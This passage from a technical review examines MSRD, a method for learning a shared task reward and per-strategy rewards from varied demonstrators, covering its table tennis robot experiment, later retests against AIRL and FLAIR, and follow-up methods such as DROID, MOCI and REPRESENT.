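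MSRD's correlations were higher than AIRL's for both hopper strategies, but two strategies are too few for a statistical test. A hopping trajectory scored higher under the hopping reward than under the crawling reward, and a crawling trajectory scored higher under the crawling reward.

### Teaching a robot to play table tennis

For the physical experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited ten graduate students and paid them to teach table tennis strokes to a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. The students taught it by taking hold of the arm and moving it to hit the ball. There were three strokes, each played forehand and backhand:

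- A push sends the ball back with little added spin, so the angle of the paddle hardly changes.
- A slice puts backspin on the ball, with a quick tilt of the paddle.
- A topspin stroke moves the paddle quickly upward.

The researchers varied the order of the strokes and sides between participants. Before each of the six combinations, participants watched a video showing how to move the arm, then practiced until they felt ready. The researchers saved three recordings of each combination from each participant, which would make 180 in all. They kept a stroke only if the ball landed on the opponent's side and the movement closely resembled the assigned style. A machine fed the balls at a fixed angle and speed, two cameras tracked them, and the system recorded the positions and speeds of the arm's joints 100 times a second.

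MSRD then trained the robot for about 30 minutes on each stroke. Each round consisted of six attempts, two per stroke. Someone had to pick up the balls and refill the feeder every few rounds, so the whole process took 2.5 hours. After training, the robot hit 83% of the balls, whether or not they landed on the other side of the table. With topspin, its best stroke, it successfully returned 90% of balls. Chen and colleagues do not give return rates for the push and the slice.

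Learning three recognizable strokes on a real robot in an afternoon is a practical success and shows that MSRD can work outside simulation. It is weaker evidence that separating the rewards helped, because the researchers did not report results for AIRL on the robot. Each policy had labeled examples of its own stroke, so AIRL trained separately on each stroke might have done as well. The feeder also sent every ball in the same way, so the experiment did not test the kind of change for which a learned reward should be most useful.

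Nobody knows the true reward behind a human stroke, so the researchers checked the learned task reward indirectly. They took nine successful demonstrations, three of each stroke, and altered the recordings to indicate that the ball had not been returned. The task reward averaged 1.476 (standard deviation 0.051) for the originals and 1.284 (standard deviation 0.042) for the altered versions.

A Friedman test, which compares ranks within each pair, gave a statistic of 9 and a p-value below 0.05. With nine pairs, 9 is the highest possible value, and it occurs only if the original scores higher than the altered version in every pair. The same difference appears in all three stroke styles, so the task reward responds to more than style.

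It is less clear that a low reward indicates failure. All the demonstrations were successful, and an artificially altered recording could get a low score just because it looks unlike them. Real misses by the robot would have made a better test, as would successful returns with a stroke that nobody had demonstrated.

The robot may have learned from one person's demonstrations instead of ten people's, although Chen's thesis does not say so. The thesis refers to the nine recordings as "each of the demonstrated trajectories", and nine is exactly the number one participant would have recorded on one side, forehand or backhand.

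The researchers chose the three strokes, taught them by video and discarded attempts that did not match, so the variety in the demonstrations did not come from personal preference. This made the labels reliable, but it left out the hard part of learning from people who choose their own approach, which is deciding what strategy each demonstration follows. Chen's thesis calls the need for labels a clear drawback and points out that a demonstration may mix several strategies in proportions that a person would struggle to judge. Jayanthi and colleagues, from the same research group, later called this requirement a "strong assumption" and set out to remove it.

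## Later tests of the method and later ways of learning from varied demonstrators

Chen's research group used MSRD as a baseline in papers from 2022, 2023 and 2025. None of these tests is independent, because each paper shares authors with the original. Each paper also introduced a new method that its authors hoped would outperform MSRD, although few people knew more about how to run MSRD.

Two papers retested MSRD in 2022. Jayanthi and colleagues compared it with DMSRD, their version for demonstrations that arrive one at a time, and Chen and colleagues compared MSRD with FLAIR. DMSRD and FLAIR are nearly the same algorithm and many of the reported figures are identical, so the two papers largely describe one test.

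### MSRD's results in the 2022 retests

The researchers used the inverted pendulum again and added Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently. The FLAIR paper also included Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot must move forward. The researchers replaced the 20 pendulum strategies from 2020 with ten simulated demonstrators trained with the DIAYN bonus, and gave MSRD a label for each.

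To test the learned task rewards, the researchers saved 10,000 trajectories at intervals during the demonstrators' own training. In 2020 they had instead added noise to finished policies. Neither paper mentions rescaling the rewards within each strategy, so these correlations probably also reflect comparisons between strategies, which the 2020 figures left out. As in 2020, AIRL learned its task reward from all the demonstrations together, without labels.

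| Task reward's correlation with the ground truth | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | about 0.78 | about 0.92 | 0.953 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.502 | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.582 |

The approximate values are derived from the papers' test statistics. MSRD beat AIRL in all three simulations, but its lead on the pendulum was much smaller than in 2020. Correlations in the other two simulations were low for every method. Chen and colleagues point out that they had again let attempts continue after a failure, so bad trajectories accumulated very large penalties, which made a high correlation harder to achieve.

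MSRD's policies did less well. For this comparison the researchers trained AIRL separately on each demonstration.

| | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, return | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 |
| Pendulum, KL divergence | 4.08 | 7.67 | 4.01 |
| Lunar Lander, return | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 |
| Lunar Lander, KL divergence | 72.0 | 70.9 | 67.2 |
| Bipedal Walker, return | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 |
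| Bipedal Walker, KL divergence | 13.0 | 32.6 | 12.1 |

The return is the true task reward that the policy earned. The KL divergence compares the states the policy visits with those in the demonstration, so lower is better. The reported divergences are estimates, and some in FLAIR's supplement are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Small differences, such as 4.08 against 4.01, mean little.

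FLAIR's supplement adds two more measures, the demonstrator's true style bonus and the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated actions. Across all four measures and three simulations, AIRL did better than MSRD in nine of twelve comparisons. Each demonstrator counted as a separate strategy, so the separate AIRL runs used the labels too. There is little sign that MSRD gained from sharing a task reward, which should have helped by letting each policy draw on the other nine demonstrators.

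MSRD may have needed more training. Jayanthi and colleagues write that they trained each method to convergence, but they gave every method only as many episodes as FLAIR had used. The supplement also lists an entropy weight of zero, so they apparently trained the policies without the entropy bonus that the 2020 algorithm includes.

Two papers give different returns for AIRL on Lunar Lander, and the difference determines whether it beat MSRD. Jayanthi and colleagues report −11,546.0, which would put AIRL behind MSRD, while the later FLAIR paper reports −7,418.1, which puts it ahead. A copying error in the earlier paper seems likely, because its table also gives −11,546.0 as AIRL's log likelihood on the pendulum, where the FLAIR paper has −29,216.5.

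Jayanthi and colleagues also checked whether each strategy-only reward gave its own demonstration the highest score. MSRD's did so for 57% of the pendulum demonstrations and 83% of those on Lunar Lander, well above the 10% expected from guessing. DMSRD's did so for 100% on both, but the test was easier for DMSRD because it had created only six strategies on the pendulum and about three on Lunar Lander. DMSRD also trains its rewards to pass this kind of test.

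### Mixing known strategies instead of labeling new ones

MSRD needs all the demonstrations at the start, each with a label. FLAIR takes them in the order they arrive and determines whether each one requires a new strategy.

1. Combine the existing policies into a mixture, whose action in each state is a weighted average of the actions those policies choose.
2. Try random sets of weights, up to 2,000 on the pendulum, and run each mixture to see how closely it matches the new demonstration.
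3. If the KL divergence falls below a chosen threshold, keep those weights and train no new policy.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the demonstration with AIRL, and keep either this policy or the best mixture, whichever is closer. A new policy that wins becomes a new strategy.
5. Update the rewards and policies with MSRD's objective and an extra term called between-class discrimination.

Averaging actions can produce very poor behavior, such as the diagonal path through the grid in Chen's thesis. FLAIR guards against this by running each mixture before accepting it.

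Between-class discrimination makes each strategy-only reward score other strategies low. Suppose a demonstration has weight w on a strategy that began with some earlier demonstration. Under that strategy's reward, the new demonstration should satisfy:

exp(total reward of the new demonstration) = w × exp(total reward of the earlier one)

With a weight of 0.25, the new total should be about 1.4 lower. With a weight of zero, training pushes the total as low as possible. The formula follows from maximum entropy if a demonstration with a quarter of its weight on a strategy is a quarter as probable under that strategy's reward. Chen and colleagues assume this, but there is no particular reason to expect it when actions are averaged.

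The extra term also narrows the possible ways to split the reward between task and strategy, which the demonstrations alone don't determine. But it favors strategies that are easy to tell apart, which doesn't necessarily make the task reward more accurate. Jayanthi and colleagues credit the term with improving the task reward, but in Chen and colleagues' pendulum test, the correlation was 0.953 with the term and 0.954 without it. The term did improve the policies, raising their average return from −129.6 to −38.5.

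From the ten demonstrations, FLAIR created an average of 6.3 strategies on the pendulum, 5.3 on Lunar Lander and 3.3 on Bipedal Walker. With 100 demonstrations, it created 17, 10 and 6. The number of strategies can therefore grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, but the researchers had made 95 of the 100 demonstrations by mixing five policies, which suited a method designed to find mixtures.

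They then tried mixtures on a table tennis robot. One person demonstrated a push, a slice, a topspin stroke and a lob, and the researchers trained a policy for each. Twenty-eight students practiced all four strokes and then demonstrated the one they preferred, so they had some choice of style, unlike the demonstrators in 2020. The researchers picked the closest match to each student's stroke from 20 ready-made mixtures. They also trained a policy from scratch for each student, using at most 20 attempts on the robot.

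The students watched the results without knowing the order and rated them on a questionnaire. For performing the task, the best mixture averaged 66.9 on a scale from 16 to 80, and learning from scratch averaged 56.6. For matching the student's style, the averages were 96.6 and 90.0 on a scale from 24 to 120. The difference in style is less certain, because its p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-tailed test and would be about 0.064 in a two-tailed test.

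Deliberately bad mixtures scored 70.3 for style, so choosing the right mixture mattered. But the study did not test reward separation, because the researchers trained the four basic policies by imitation, without learning a reward, and did not include MSRD.

### Learning from stored data

AIRL, MSRD and FLAIR all have to run their policies during training, which is impractical for a vehicle on Mars. *DROID* (Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns from stored demonstrations alone. For each action, it estimates an immediate reward and a Q-value, the total reward expected to follow from taking the action. It splits both into a shared part and a part for each strategy, and penalizes the size of the strategy parts. The shared Q-values let DROID transfer what it learns about choosing actions from one strategy to another, in addition to what it learns about rewards.

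The researchers applied DROID to routes that 37 planners at NASA had designed for the Curiosity rover over 154 Martian days. They treated each planner as a separate strategy and had only two to five days of data for each. They found statistically significant differences between seven pairs of planners, though some of this variety came from the terrain.

On days left out of training, DROID's routes ended an average of 0.277 from the goal on the paper's scale. The best rival averaged 2.755. An offline adaptation of MSRD, which split only the reward, averaged 7.462, much worse than its 4.476 on the training days. This suggests that the shared Q-values helped DROID cope with new terrain. (The abstract on *DROID*'s proceedings page mentions 163 days and gives slightly different percentages for the improvements.)

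Jayanthi and colleagues also trained new policies on the learned rewards, which the 2020 experiments had not done. On the Mars task, policies trained on DROID's reward ended 0.433 from the goal, while those trained on MSRD's ended 1.268 from it. On a cart-and-pole task, however, DROID's reward produced paths slightly further from the demonstrations than MSRD's did, and both did worse than some simpler methods. DROID still needs a strategy label for every demonstration.

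### Styles that nobody demonstrated

FLAIR can only average the strategies it has learned. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) set out to produce new styles, such as running at 2 meters per second after seeing demonstrations at 1 and 3. Their method, Guided Strategy Discovery, builds on InfoGAIL and represents style with continuous numbers, z, which it infers without labels.

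It uses MSRD's way of separating what people share from their individual styles. Its discriminator adds a shared score, f(s, a), to a score that depends on style, g(s, a, z), and a penalty on g² moves as much as possible into f. A high f marks states and actions relevant to the task. The method then limits how much the inferred style can change from one step to the next, and this limit is loosest where f is high. A robot that moves objects can therefore learn to put them in different places without learning pointless detours.

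Sreeramdass and colleagues tested the method on a running robot, a driving task and a robot arm that places objects. On average, it came about 21% closer to unseen speeds, distances and positions than competing methods did. Adding the shared score to InfoGAIL without the limit on style made the arm's results worse, so the score was not enough by itself. They left MSRD out of the comparison because it learns a finite set of behaviors and has little ability to discover new ones.

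### Shared objectives and shared prohibitions

In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that all experts care about the same several objectives but weigh them differently, rather than sharing a single goal. Their method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a reward for every objective from each expert and penalizes differences between the experts' versions. They call the resulting agreement "reward consensus". The penalty resembles the one in MSRD's original training objective, but this method represents individual preferences as a set of weights, so the learned rewards can be used for someone who weighs the objectives in a new way. A separate network predicts the weights when they have not been recorded.

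In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) treat prohibitions as what demonstrators share, much as drivers who want different things are bound by the same road rules. Their method, MOCI, sorts unlabeled demonstrations into types and learns a set of reward weights for each type. It then marks a state that nobody visited as forbidden if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. For example, if four routes are equally attractive, forbidding one raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/4 to 1/3.

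Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids where some travelers preferred grass, others preferred rocks, and nobody could enter water. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Modeling the different preferences contributed little to this improvement. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0233 with two types of traveler in the model and 0.0267 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

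MOCI also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because no demonstrator happened to enter them. MSRD can similarly treat a habit shared by all demonstrators as part of the goal.

### Demonstrators who fall short of the task

MSRD assumes that demonstrations are near-optimal. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) tested it without that assumption by stopping the demonstrators' training early, using two strategies in each simulation. The correlation between MSRD's task reward and the true reward was 0.551 on the hopper, compared with 0.943 in 2020, and 0.709 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. On a double pendulum, the correlation averaged −0.303 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.750.

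An earlier algorithm from the same group, designed for imperfect demonstrations, did slightly better than MSRD on all three, even though it ignored the strategies. So MSRD's strategy labels did not make up for the demonstrators' lack of skill.

Xue and colleagues' new method, REPRESENT, first learns a policy and a reward for each strategy. It adds increasing amounts of noise to each policy and fits a smooth curve to the resulting decline in reward. It then trains a task reward and strategy-only rewards whose sum follows the curve, using MSRD's penalty and FLAIR's between-class discrimination. Because the curve shows what makes performance worse, the rewards can also guide learning toward behavior better than the demonstrators'.

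REPRESENT's task rewards had correlations between 0.929 and 0.999. New policies trained on the task reward alone averaged 1,692 on the hopper, where the demonstrators averaged 1,393, and 3,540 on HalfCheetah, where the demonstrators averaged 1,208. These results support MSRD's idea of adding a task reward to a strategy-only reward, but not its use of AIRL to learn them. Xue and colleagues did not train policies on MSRD's task reward for comparison.

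### When another demonstrator reduces ambiguity

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to examine MSRD's central argument that varied demonstrators reveal more about the task. They start with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the demonstrations, instead of trying to find a single reward straight away.

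Their rewards are never negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. A demonstrator's score is the average reward for the pairs they use, with later steps counting for less. Their shortfall is the gap between this score and the best possible one. The method requires a stated limit, ε, on each demonstrator's shortfall under the true reward. The feasible set contains only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

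Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 50 pairs between them. One reward that fits them all gives 1/50, or 0.02, for each of those pairs and nothing elsewhere. All of them earn 0.02, the maximum. A new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on other pairs earns only 0.016, a shortfall of 0.004. If their stated limit is below 0.004, this reward drops out and the set becomes strictly smaller. In general, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

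ε < α/n

where α is the share of time spent on new pairs and n is the number of pairs already used. Other demonstrators may shrink it too, since this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Some ambiguity always remains, because no demonstrator can rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be worse.

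Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Having varied demonstrators was very useful here, but they differed in knowledge rather than taste. Kim and colleagues did not test MSRD and cite the 2020 paper only as an example involving demonstrators with different levels of proficiency.

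Kim and colleagues' result depends on the stated limits. If these are too generous, a new demonstrator may rule out nothing, and if they are too strict, the true reward may be excluded. For example, a tennis player who loves topspin may lose a few points by overusing it, so treating that player as perfect would exclude the true goal of winning. When nobody knows the right limits, they suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

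MSRD has no such limits, so a new strategy need not rule out any task reward, because the strategy's own flexible strategy-only reward can make up the difference. A firm cap on the strategy-only rewards would change this, but MSRD's penalty doesn't set one. If the weighted strategy-only reward always lay between −b and b, a demonstrator who maximized the combined reward could fall short on the task by at most 2b, as Kim and colleagues score it, and 2b could then serve as ε.
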